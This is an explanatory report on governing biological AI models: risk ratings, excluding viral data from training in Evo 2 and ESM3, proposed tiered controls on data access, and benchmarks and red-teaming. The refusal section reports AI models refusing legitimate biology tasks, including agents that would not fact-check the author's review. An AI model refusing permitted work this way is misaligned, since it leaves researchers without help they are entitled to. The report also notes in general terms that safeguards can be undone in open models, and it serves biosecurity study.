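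### Capabilities of concern

Pannu and colleagues start from the categories of dual-use research that scientists and US officials had already singled out for risk assessment. For each category, they list an AI capability that could lead to a similar result. The list is illustrative and deliberately general. When the paper appeared, researchers had fully achieved and scientifically validated only one of the listed capabilities.

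A shorter list in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security submission includes designing virus subtypes that escape immunity, helping a pathogen spread within or between species, and modelling the spread of disease from pathogen genomes. Public health agencies have good reasons to do this kind of modelling, so an entry on the list is better understood as a reason to look closely at a model than to restrict it.

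Pannu and colleagues prefer to select models for review by their capabilities rather than by a list of named pathogens, for much the same reason that US research policy has moved away from such lists. They think lists remain useful for controlling physical organisms. They would have evaluators start with capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic, because a transmissible pathogen can keep spreading, while a toxin harms only the people it reaches. They acknowledge that traditional biosafety gives more attention to common but less severe accidents. A biosafety officer and a pandemic specialist might therefore reasonably rate the same model differently.

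The paper also recommends that evaluators decide in advance how much ability is too much and what will happen if a model exceeds that limit. Otherwise, a developer with a finished model and a publication date has a strong incentive to argue that the result is acceptable. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend this too. One measure they suggest is the percentage of steps in a laboratory process that AI has fully automated, which evaluators could test on harmless microbes.

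Selecting models by capability is difficult because somebody has to test a model to find out whether it has the capability that would justify testing it. Rivera favours capability thresholds over compute thresholds but notes that few suitable evaluations exist. The Johns Hopkins centre partly avoids the problem by starting from developers' own claims. Developers already publish test results to show that their models work, and the useful ability is often the same as the worrying one. For example, a model that helps vaccine makers prepare for future variants has to predict those variants well.

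This is a sensible place to start, although developers could leave a claim out of a paper if they expected it to trigger a review. Competition for publications and users discourages such omissions, since developers rarely gain by hiding how well a model performs.

The strictest thresholds may currently cover few models. Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND study of safeguards against AI-enabled biological weapons, said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that capabilities were advancing very fast but that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed". Guerra was more concerned about open tools and data, including those from universities, than about the proprietary ones that drug companies already keep to themselves.

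### "If-then" triggers

The National Academies committee proposed linked triggers, first for data and then for capabilities. It recommended that the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), continuously monitor new datasets and models. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a commentary on the committee's report, reproduces the recommendation.

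If researchers establish clear links between viral sequences and virulence, the agencies should test whether AI models can predict or design that trait. If models become able to infer from sequences how pathogens spread or cause disease, the agencies should watch for attempts to modify existing pathogens. If a model could predictably generate a new virus that can replicate, they should assess the risk of weapons development. The reasoning is that models need good data to acquire these abilities, so a new dataset gives early warning.

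The approach avoids restricting research because of abilities that models may never develop. But the "then" in each example is for the government to increase its scrutiny, and none requires a developer to delay a release. Pannu and colleagues propose thresholds that would fill this gap by attaching an action to each result.

People will also argue over what the triggers' wording means. A reader could call the phage results predictable, since King's team obtained several working viruses from one batch, or unpredictable, since most of the designs failed. To settle this, someone would have to set the success rate at which results count as predictable.

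### Rating the tools that already exist

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to rank existing tools in their Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools, published in September 2025. Zakaria (2026) describes the method in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND Europe presentation. The team defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, viral vector design, prediction of pathogen properties, and software for planning and automating experiments. The team found 1,131 tools, slightly more than Chan and colleagues give for the same inventory, and chose 57 state-of-the-art tools for detailed assessment.

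The assessors judged each tool's misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and accessibility, and combined these judgments into one score. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports how many tools fall in the top two bands, and subtracting these from the total gives the number of remaining tools.

| Band | Tools | Share of the 57 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Action recommended |
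| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider action after a case-by-case assessment |
| Lowest band | 29 | 51% | No immediate action needed |

According to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary on the *International AI Safety Report*, 61.5 percent of the tools in the red band (eight of 13) were fully open. A rating comes too late to affect their release, but it can still help DNA suppliers and laboratories decide what to look for.

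The team picked the 57 tools because they were advanced, so the result doesn't show that 23 percent of all biological AI models belong in the red band. Availability also counts towards the score, so openness helps push a tool into that band. The figures are more useful as a guide to the scale of the task. A panel could examine a few dozen models of this kind in depth, but not a thousand.

The index is already becoming outdated, because most of the 57 tools appeared in the 18 months before the research and newer ones will have followed. RAND is building an observatory to update the ratings. Software will find and sort new tools, and experts will review those that look most important.

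#### How many models carry safeguards

Epoch AI found documented safeguards in only 3.2 percent of the models in its database. Large language models from the leading companies made up more than half of the models with safeguards. Among the other models, the figure was 1.4 percent. The *International AI Safety Report* found safeguards in 3 percent of a different sample of 375 tools. Assessment before release was also rare. Of the models in Epoch AI's database, 2.5 percent had a documented risk assessment and 2.3 percent reported a test for dangerous abilities.

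Software extracted most of this information from published papers. Epoch AI's staff checked every safeguard that the software found, but the data may omit safeguards that it missed or that developers never described. A low overall figure is less alarming because it includes models that may not need any safeguard, such as one that predicts whether a drug will bind to a protein. The important figure is the share of high-risk models with safeguards. Outsiders cannot readily calculate that share, because Epoch AI withholds the safeguard data from its public database and offers them only to people with a legitimate interest.

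The same survey found that developers had released the weights of about 23 percent of models and the code for running 58 percent, which gives a clearer picture of openness than a count of tools with any open component. Only 3.8 percent were available solely through a hosted interface, the option that would let developers supervise use. There is still room to decide how to release many future models.

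### NTI's four risk levels

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a report for the non-profit security organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), gives developers a way to rate a model themselves. The resulting level helps determine who should have access to the model and in what form. The framework gives one example for each level.

| Level | Misuse-relevant capability | NTI's example |
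|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very low | A model that learns from protein sequences and structures and predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules |
| 2 | Low | A broad model of proteins or genomes that works across many forms of life but has no experimental validation |
| 3 | Medium | A model that designs variants of adeno-associated virus, a common carrier for gene therapy, that can evade existing immunity |
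| 4 | High | A model trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data on how different variants function |

A developer begins by comparing the model with a table of misuse scenarios, adapted from the Global Risk Index, for each of the eight categories of tool. The closer the model comes to making one of these scenarios possible, the higher its level. Three further factors can raise the level:

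- The model uses new experimental data instead of publicly available data. Data on pathogens are scarce, so new measurements may give a model abilities that others lack.
- It can produce novel designs, especially designs that differ greatly from anything in nature and that work in the laboratory.
- It can make designs or predictions for a wide range of organisms or their parts.

The gene-therapy example shows how these considerations interact. Doctors use the virus to carry genes into a patient's cells, and the treatment may fail if the patient is already immune to it. A model that helps avoid this immunity has an obvious medical purpose. It also produces new variants and has an ability on the lists of capabilities of concern, and that ability places it above the lower levels. But Carter and Butchello consider it unlikely to work for other viruses, so the third factor does not apply. The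 model stays below level 4, for which the example involves high-risk pathogens and new data on the effects of changing them.

The level 2 example is far more general than the gene-therapy model, but nobody has validated it experimentally, and breadth alone is not enough to move it to a higher level. A rule based on compute would probably reverse the order of these two models, and a list of dangerous pathogens would probably miss the gene-therapy model.

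However, the framework does not weight the factors. A serious gene-therapy group would probably test its designs in the laboratory and use the results to improve the model. The first factor would then also apply, and the framework leaves unclear whether that would move the model to level 4. Carter and Butchello present the levels as a starting point. They would prefer a full risk assessment that also covers who might misuse the model, what else they would need and how likely they are to succeed, but many developers lack the expertise and money for one.

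#### Models that work with other models

A model's rating can also become outdated when a different system improves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI companies, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) of combined risks from biological tools and AI agents. Agents are general-purpose models that can plan a task and operate other software.

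In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven such agents for RAND. The agents could carry out initial interactions with biological tools, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. The researchers call for further tests of the agents' design abilities, so their results should not be taken as evidence that an agent can complete a dangerous design.

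Models are commonly given a low rating because only specialists can operate them, but this reason is weaker if an AI agent can supply some of the missing skill. Zakaria likewise warns against treating technical complexity as a safeguard. As agents improve, a model may belong at a higher level than it did a year earlier, even if its developer hasn't changed it. The developer could respond by tightening access if the model is on a hosted interface. Access can't be tightened once weights are public, so the first rating of an open-weight model has to allow for agents that don't exist yet.

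### Who assigns the level

The developer is the obvious choice to rate a model, but also has the most to lose from a high rating. A low rating allows open release, which brings users, citations and collaborators, while a high one brings user checks, hosting costs and perhaps a delay. The Johns Hopkins centre adds that developers may avoid testing for dangerous abilities because they fear stigma or producing hazardous information.

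Bloomfield and colleagues expect voluntary assessment to fall short, even without bad faith, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, often know little about biosecurity and have no standard method to follow. They point out that society does not rely on scientists' voluntary promises to protect human research subjects or to handle live Ebola virus safely. Responses to the Rosetta Commons survey support the concern about expertise.

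Bloomfield and colleagues would give a US federal agency the power to require an independent biosafety and biosecurity evaluation before a model's release, regardless of who funded the model. Officials would design the tests with specialists in machine learning, infectious disease, ethics and biosecurity, and would start with a presumption in favour of openness. This would make hybrid review legally enforceable. It would also cover much of the field, because 58 percent of the 59 publications they examined had at least one US author, as did 18 of the 20 models trained with the most compute. But a US rule would still leave gaps, because the 57 tools in the Global Risk Index came from 24 countries.

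The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also suggested an earlier check at the developer's institution. A review entity of biosecurity and AI experts would examine a proposal before anyone trained the model, judge what abilities the model could reasonably be expected to have, and refuse approval if necessary. Rivera similarly wanted the government to define a narrow class of computational pathogen research that would need review before funding and again before release. The July 2026 policy adopted neither idea.

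Outside assessors are another possibility. The Johns Hopkins centre proposes that grants include money reserved for assessment, and that the AI Safety Institute publish guidance for assessors and their clients. But the institute would not verify that assessors followed it. Developers who chose and paid their own assessor would have a reason to pick a lenient one, so it would be better for the funder to choose.

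RAND's observatory could rate a model without its developer's cooperation. RAND plans to publish summaries and reserve the details for trusted governments. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the original index did not name the finalist tools it assessed. Withholding this information avoids giving anyone a guide to the most dangerous models, but it also prevents other scientists from checking the ratings, and a developer may not learn that its tool is in the red band. RAND will offer developers a separate calculator for rating their own models, "without functioning as a safety certificate".

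Carter and Butchello say that there are no best practices for assigning levels, and that well-resourced developers improvised the assessments they have carried out on their own models. Experts also disagree about what to measure. Rivera wants tests of how much a biological model helps a non-expert, like the ones evaluators run on chatbots. The Johns Hopkins centre thinks such trials make little sense for a biological model on its own, because the main worry is that it could produce something new, even for an expert.

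Given this uncertainty, it seems reasonable to let developers clear plainly low-risk models themselves and have outsiders confirm the level of all others. The lowest ratings would then most need checking, because a developer who wrongly chose level 1 would face no further review. A funder could check a sample of level 1 ratings before the models' weights go online, much as the July 2026 policy allows audits of scientists' attestations.

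## Controls on the data used for training

A developer who expects a high risk rating can try to lower the risk before training starts by leaving out the data most likely to give the model a dangerous ability. Developers of some of the best-known biological AI models already exclude such data. But one developer's choice to exclude data doesn't prevent others from using it. In February 2026, a group of biosecurity and AI researchers proposed that those who produce or store the most sensitive data should also limit who can use it.

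### Why a gap in the data weakens a model

During training, a genome model receives a stretch of DNA and estimates which of the four letters comes next. The training software adjusts the weights to make the correct letter more probable. After trillions of these predictions, the model assigns high probabilities to sequences that resemble natural genomes and low probabilities to others. Researchers can use these probabilities to judge whether a mutation is likely to be harmful, because a change that makes a gene much less probable often damages it. They can also generate new DNA by having the model pick probable letters one at a time.

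A biological AI model can learn some patterns from almost any genome, such as the code in which three DNA letters stand for one amino acid. But many viral genes have no close relatives in the organisms that viruses infect, so if the developer leaves a whole class of viruses out of the training data, the model has little basis for distinguishing a working member of that class from a sequence that only looks plausible.

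Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) base their February proposal, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, on the same assumption, that a model's abilities stay close to the information in its training data. They say this needs more testing. Much of the evidence so far comes from Evo 2 and ESM3, two models whose developers left viruses out of the training data.

### Evo 2

The Arc Institute and the chipmaker NVIDIA released Evo 2 in February 2025, with collaborators at Stanford and two University of California campuses. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) describes two main versions, with 7 billion and 40 billion weights. The model can take in a million DNA letters at a time, more than the genome of some bacteria.

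Evo 2's training set, OpenGenome2, contains about 8.8 trillion letters of DNA. Nearly 7 trillion come from eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals, plants and fungi. The rest come mostly from bacteria, similar single-celled organisms called archaea, and phages. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* reports that the set includes more than 128,000 whole genomes. Evo 1's training set had only 300 billion letters and no eukaryotes.

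Brixi and colleagues estimate that training the larger version of Evo 2 took 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 20 times the reporting threshold for biological models in the 2023 executive order. That order was no longer in force when Evo 2 was released, and the developers took their precautions voluntarily.

#### What the developers left out

Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes from the training data, as they had for Evo 1, but kept phages. They planned to publish the model and did not want to spread the ability to manipulate or design viruses that cause human disease. The exclusion covers much more than those viruses, including ones that infect only plants or insects. A broad exclusion is simple to apply, and it also keeps out the animal viruses most closely related to human ones.

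Brixi and colleagues report working on the data exclusion and on safety tests with the experts who had raised concerns in *AI and biosecurity*, a 2024 *Science* article. Jassi Pannu, Madelena Ng and Tina Hernandez-Boussard co-wrote both that article and the Evo 2 paper.

This was an informal version of hybrid review. It gave critics a part in the project while they could still influence the model. But co-authors are not independent reviewers, because they share credit for the model and have some interest in its success.

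#### What the tests found

The developers first measured Evo 2's perplexity on the excluded viruses. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next DNA letter. A model that guessed evenly among the four letters would score 4, and one that always predicted correctly with full confidence would score 1. Evo 2's perplexity was high on viruses that infect eukaryotes, so it predicted their genomes poorly.

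One test compared Evo 2's probabilities with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins. Evo 2 did about as well as leading models built specifically for proteins on bacterial and human proteins, but its scores showed no correlation with the measurements for proteins from viruses that infect people.

In the last test, Brixi and colleagues tried to make Evo 2 generate proteins from human viruses. The generated proteins matched the natural ones about as closely as random sequences would. They call the full set of tests one of the most comprehensive evaluations of a biological foundation model to date, and add that the field needs more tests and more ways to reduce risk.

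The contrast with bacterial and human proteins is the most persuasive part of this evidence because it suggests that the weakness is specific to the missing class. It does not show how much of the weakness comes from the exclusion, since viruses may be difficult for such models even when they are included in the training data. Bloomfield and colleagues call for systematic comparisons of models trained with and without particular datasets, which would help separate the two explanations.

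#### The decision to release everything

The developers published the weights, the code for training and running the model, and the full training set. They also opened a website where anyone can generate and score DNA sequences. They argued that openness lets other scientists examine the model, reproduce the results and build on them, though they accepted that it could lead to unforeseen accidents or misuse.

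By the time *Nature* published the work in 2026, people had downloaded the model more than 88,000 times from the code-sharing site GitHub and the training set more than 48,000 times, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*. Scientists had used the model to study genetic risk for Alzheimer's disease, harmful mutations in farm animals and how DNA folds inside cells. None of this work depended on the excluded viruses, which suggests that many users lost little from the exclusion.

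The release also made protection depend mostly on excluding data from training, because the developers gave up the supervision that a hosted interface allows. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, an article by engineers who work on vaccine manufacturing and health security, similarly describes a trade-off in which openness speeds up discovery and widens access but makes later control harder.

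### The filtering in ESM3-open

EvolutionaryScale, the company behind the protein model ESM3, combined data exclusion with restricted release. It offers three sizes of ESM3 through a hosted interface, the largest with 98 billion weights, but has published the weights of only a small version, ESM3-open.

According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the summary published with the weights, the company removed data related to viruses from the training set. It also removed some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins, and filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does. This goes further than the exclusion in Evo 2, which covered only viruses and left phages in the data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that ESM3 performed noticeably worse on virus-related tests without the viral proteins.

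Two capable teams therefore made different choices about which data to exclude. Pannu told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data pose a meaningful risk, so some make their best guess and voluntarily leave out viral data. Judging by Epoch AI's survey of safeguards, most developers do not exclude such data.

### What exclusion costs, and where it falls short

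Many people have good reasons to want a model that works well on viruses. The National Academies committee observed that the main way to keep an ability out of a model is to exclude large amounts of data, and that this would hamper work on viral vector vaccines, which use a modified virus to deliver their contents. The committee also noted that the most competitive AI systems are generally trained on enormous amounts of general data first and specialised later. A developer who excludes a large class of data loses some of the benefit of that broad training.

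A rule as broad as the one for Evo 2 excludes many harmless and useful viruses. Adeno-associated virus, the common gene therapy carrier that appears in NTI's risk levels, infects human cells, so it is excluded. Viruses that attack crops are excluded too. Researchers in these fields have to use a different model, and nobody has measured how this affects their work.

A narrower exclusion would have fewer drawbacks, but designing one requires knowing which data produce which abilities. Allison Berke of RAND, a co-author of the February proposal, told Pappas that this link is unclear. A model might need data on a particular virus to reproduce it, or it might be able to extrapolate from a general collection of viral genomes, which would be harder to guard against.

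Excluding viruses from the training data also does not address other hazards. The Evo 2 training set includes more than 113,000 genomes of bacteria and archaea, which the developers' virus tests do not cover. Putting viruses first was reasonable because they dominate most lists of pandemic threats, but the exclusion weakened only one ability, and nobody has shown that the model is safe in general. This kind of control requires a virologist to choose which class to exclude and an evaluator to check the effect.

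Published studies also find that data exclusion can be partly undone once a model's weights are open, although Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by Kovac, call it an open question how easily and how far. A funder should therefore lower an open model's risk rating somewhat if data were excluded from its training, but keep reviewing the model.

### The phages designed with Evo models

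Excluding data from training became a public issue in August 2026, when *Science* published the phage genomes that King and colleagues had designed with Evo 1 and Evo 2. Arc Institute reported that Evo 2 performed better than Evo 1. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reported that a mixture of the new phages killed *E. coli* strains that had become resistant to the natural phage used as the template.

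The experiment did not test the exclusion, because the developers had kept phages in both models' training data. The results do fit the theory behind exclusion, since the models helped produce working viruses from a class they had trained on, while Evo 2 gave roughly random results for a class excluded from its training data. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the phage team worked from a template and built its designs in a laboratory, while the tests on human viral proteins took place only on a computer.

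Some readers think the achievement has been oversold, including eukaryote, a blogger with academic training in phages. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026) compares the team's model to a language model trained heavily on one famous poem and then asked for a poem with the same plot. In eukaryote's view, the model had learned one phage very well but had not learned to write viruses. Eukaryote would still like this research to stop while it is at an early stage.

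The scepticism about novelty is fair, and it weakens any claim that the same approach would soon work for a virus without a well-studied template. It is less reassuring for policy, because a rule on dangerous viruses has to cover close variants of known ones, whether or not they are considered novel.

Inglesby and Hanke, who wrote the paper's accompanying commentary, called the exclusion commendable but wanted more than voluntary restraint by developers. They argued that researchers should not use such models to generate genomes of pathogens that infect eukaryotes, according to *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. They fear that existing countermeasures might not contain such a pathogen. They also asked for legally required screening of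 DNA orders, and Kovac reports that they suggested action by NIH and the World Health Organization.

The proposed limit nearly matches the exclusion in the Evo models, but it applies to what scientists do rather than to what one model can do. It would still apply if someone used a different model or altered an Evo model. US policy supports the limit only in part. The July 2026 policy on high-risk research would require extra review of many proposals to build such a virus or refuse them funding, but it does not prohibit designing one on a computer.

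The phage team supported excluding sensitive viral sequences from training. It also advised anyone who designs whole genomes to consult safety specialists throughout the project, as Zhang reported in *AI generates functional phages from scratch for the first time* (2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. Ongoing advice would suit research in which each new batch of designs can change the risk. The team thought existing safety frameworks could cover this kind of work with some adaptation.

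Others worry about too much secrecy. *Developments in AI designed viruses demonstrate why such research must be done*, an opinion article from BMJ Group, argues for openness but acknowledges the risks of misuse and unintended ecological effects. It adds that bacteria can suddenly become completely resistant to a phage, so doctors who rely on phages will need a steady supply of new ones. Openness about experiments is compatible with limits on a few datasets, and the February proposal is an attempt to combine the two.

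### Biosecurity Data Levels

The proposal grew out of a 2025 meeting marking 50 years since the Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on precautions for early genetic engineering (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, *Scaling Laws*, 2026). Afterward, more than 100 researchers signed a statement supporting controls on data, among other measures. Axios reported that they had endorsed the framework itself, but the statement came out about a year before the framework's levels did, so it is better evidence of support for the general idea than for this version.

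Bloomfield and colleagues published a short version of their proposal in *Science* and a longer paper on the technical and legal details. They sort data into levels by what a model could learn from the data, and restrict access more tightly at each level.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | None, though the provider may monitor use |
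| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they can infect | Accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance, with the strictest technical controls |

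The higher levels mainly cover data that connect a virus's genes to its behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues see the scarcity of such data as an opportunity, because computing power and programming skill are spreading quickly while good pathogen data remain expensive and take expertise to produce.

#### How researchers would use restricted data

At the two highest levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send their code to the system, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already use this arrangement for patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England and a national COVID-19 database in the United States.

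Bloomfield and colleagues would extend the check on results to models, and would not let researchers take away the raw weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. The control on this data would therefore also determine how the model could be released. Bloomfield and colleagues also expect tighter control of the most sensitive data to benefit open models by easing some of the concern about publishing weights.

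No health system of this kind was built for training large AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that the environments would need expensive computing facilities, and they want Congress to fund a shared platform so small laboratories can comply. They also acknowledge that several of their proposed security tools, such as hidden marks for tracing leaked data, are immature.

#### Why only new data would count

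The governance rules would cover only newly created data. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist, writes for NTI that removing information already on the internet would probably not work and could harm research and public health systems that depend on it. Most of the data needed to train future models does not exist yet, so Yassif thinks there is still time to control it.

This limit makes the proposal more practical but leaves a large gap, because the virus genomes that the Evo developers left out would remain public and another developer could include them without breaking any rule. The levels would therefore supplement data exclusion, which can keep old public data out of a particular model. They could keep new data away from unvetted users, whatever model those users plan to train.

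#### Who would decide

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write and regularly revise the classification rules, specifying which virus families, kinds of data and quantities belong at each level. Hybrid review would take place when the rules are written, so each university would not have to find its own machine learning expert.

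Before collecting data, the lead scientist would classify the project, ideally with a simple tool from the board. An institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would bind private companies as well as holders of federal grants, which neither NIH's biosafety rules nor the July 2026 policy can do.

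Much of this design responds to faults in earlier systems. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise vague standards that require non-experts to guess at the results of research, and they object to leaving oversight entirely to institutions with an interest in the work. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary and are hard to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues would have NIH write a first version of the rules if Congress does not act quickly.

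The plan depends on the board turning broad descriptions into rules that a busy scientist can apply. The description "traits of viruses likely to infect people", for example, is no more precise than the wording in current US research policy. Bloomfield and colleagues call their examples preliminary and want the board to settle the details through experiments.

#### What the levels borrow from the laboratory

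The BDL name deliberately echoes laboratory biosafety levels (BSLs), and both systems give trained people regulated access to something hazardous. Bloomfield and colleagues say the two are otherwise unrelated. Data at BDL-3 need not come from a BSL-3 laboratory, so a committee could not infer the data level from the laboratory's containment level.

The comparison also fails when something escapes. A laboratory can often contain a spill, and a pathogen needs hosts to spread, but a dataset can be copied perfectly in seconds and nobody can recall it once it is online. Data controls therefore have to work the first time, which is a reason to apply them to a small amount of data and enforce them well.

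### Objections from open science

The most concrete objection is that the controls could slow research during an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who admires the proposal, applies it to early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on 10 January, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus enters human cells, and vaccine makers used the results to choose their candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that research might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

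Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem and proposed lifting restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But in January 2020, an expert panel would have had to grant an exception for a virus whose importance nobody yet understood, and the panel might not even have met. The Virginia academic concludes that an exception must work quickly and without long deliberation.

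One solution would be to keep data on any newly discovered human virus open by default until the board decides otherwise. That would protect the early response, but it would leave the data unrestricted when scientists know least about how dangerous the virus is. The experience of COVID-19 favours openness in the first weeks, when delay is certain to do harm and misuse is only a possibility.

The restricted class may be wider than the narrow subset of biological data its supporters describe. Their description fits BDL-3 and BDL-4, but the examples for BDL-1 include sequences from any virus that infects eukaryotes. Read literally, the rule would cover new genomes from routine monitoring of flu, livestock diseases and crop viruses, unless an outbreak exception applied. Yassif says it is still unresolved how broad the controls must be to work. A government could reasonably start with the top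 two levels, where there is little data and the case for control is strongest.

Some critics may doubt that the levels restrict the right data. The proposal treats measurements of how viruses behave as especially sensitive, because genomes alone are a poor guide to traits such as transmissibility. Yet several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses function, and Bloomfield and colleagues cite the phage work as an example. They accept that the framework would need revision if models can learn enough from large collections of sequences. Those collections are mostly public already, so the revised levels might have less data to restrict.

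There is also political pressure to make more data available. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that US leadership in biotechnology depends on better access to high-quality biological data prepared for AI. The White House's Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, aims to train AI systems on huge scientific datasets. Wider access and data controls are partly compatible, because CNAS also wants the data to be secure. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that common standards for sensitive data would also improve the data's quality for legitimate users.

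Pannu's general reply is that legitimate researchers would keep their access, but sensitive data would no longer be posted "anonymously on the internet where no one can track who downloads it", as Pannu told Axios. Scientists already accept similar conditions for patient records, which *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) cites as a helpful precedent because the procedures are familiar. The comparison is imperfect because people expect their medical history to stay private, while virologists have spent years persuading one another to share sequences quickly.

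### Sharing data across borders

A national rule would do little if laboratories elsewhere published the same kinds of data. Bloomfield and colleagues say the framework can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules. They are optimistic because no country gains from the spread of dangerous abilities, and because governments have cooperated on large data projects before, including the Human Genome Project. But the partners in that project agreed to share data, which is easier than agreeing to withhold it.

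The first country to act would also put its own scientists at a disadvantage, because they would face extra checks that competitors abroad did not. Foreign colleagues might lose access to data they had used freely. Accreditation could be especially difficult for researchers in countries with few recognised institutions, even though new outbreaks begin in some of those countries. An international agreement would need to settle, before an emergency, whose credentials count.

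Pannu accepts that nobody knows when the worst abilities might appear, but argues that this uncertainty favours early action because experts have repeatedly failed to predict progress in AI. The argument is strongest for data that laboratories have not yet produced. A funder can attach an access condition to a new experiment at modest cost and remove it later if the danger was exaggerated, but cannot add one after the data have been published.

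## Testing models, and the government institutes that test them

A developer who leaves data out of training has to test the finished model to learn whether the exclusion worked. Evaluators look for biological risk in four main ways. They set exam-style questions, have experts try to obtain harmful help, give AI agents tasks that involve biological software, and run trials comparing people who work with AI to people who work without it. Evaluators designed nearly all of these tests for general-purpose models, and only some suit biological AI models.

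### Question sets

A question set, or benchmark, is the cheapest test to repeat. Specialists write questions and answers, and evaluators compare the model's replies with those answers. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, built the widely used Virology Capabilities Test and unpublished sets on molecular biology and human pathogens. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI*, the group's account of its year, that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited SecureBio's tests in documents about major releases.

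*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI's analysis of testing by eight AI companies, found that models had rapidly reached near-top scores on every publicly described benchmark in the companies' latest reports, even on questions written to capture practical laboratory skill.

*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines which benchmark questions still distinguish between AI models. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to work out how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Many of the questions no longer distinguish between models, but a harder group still does. Recent models made most of their gains on these harder questions, which cover tasks that experts think are relevant to real risk. A reviewer who sees only an overall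 score would miss this, so it is worth asking for results on the hard questions alone.

Even hard test questions are only an indirect measure of real hazard. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a review that draws on hundreds of papers, has the gap between test results and hazard as its main theme. Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, has worked in or near biodefence for about 15 years. Mueller and Donoughe, whose organisation licenses its tests to AI companies, also say it is an open question how scores translate into changes in risk.

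### Refusals and red-teaming

In red-teaming, experts pose as malicious users and try to get past a model's safeguards. At Signature Science (2025), a US consulting firm that offers this service, specialists in biological and chemical threats check whether the model's help is accurate and whether it goes beyond what a person could easily find elsewhere. The second check matters because a model that only repeats a textbook adds little risk.

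Refusal benchmarks apply a similar idea to a fixed list of requests. In *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, Wintermute, Watson and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional ones that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard, then tried them on 16 combinations of model and supporting software. Refusal rates ran from 7 to 74 percent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 percent on the hazardous ones, so some setups refused much legitimate work and others let nearly everything through.

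Turner ran into the same problem while writing the review. Turner asked a group of AI agents to check its facts, but nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, so Turner finished the checking by hand.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that the models best at refusing dangerous requests did worse on permitted ones. Most of the mistaken refusals involved questions close to dangerous knowledge, and few involved plainly harmless biology, so SecureBio thinks a better definition of the boundary between permitted and dangerous requests would help. Biologists would have to draw that boundary, and AI developers would have to teach it to the model. There is also no agreed way to judge whether a company's safeguards work or to compare them with another company's, according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier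 AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*.

A biological AI model on its own has no conversational interface through which to refuse requests. If its provider hosts the model and adds a filter to the interface, red-teamers can test the filter. *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), advice to the US government from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), notes that such a filter would have to handle that model's particular inputs and outputs, and that users could remove it from a fully open model.

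### Agents that use biological tools

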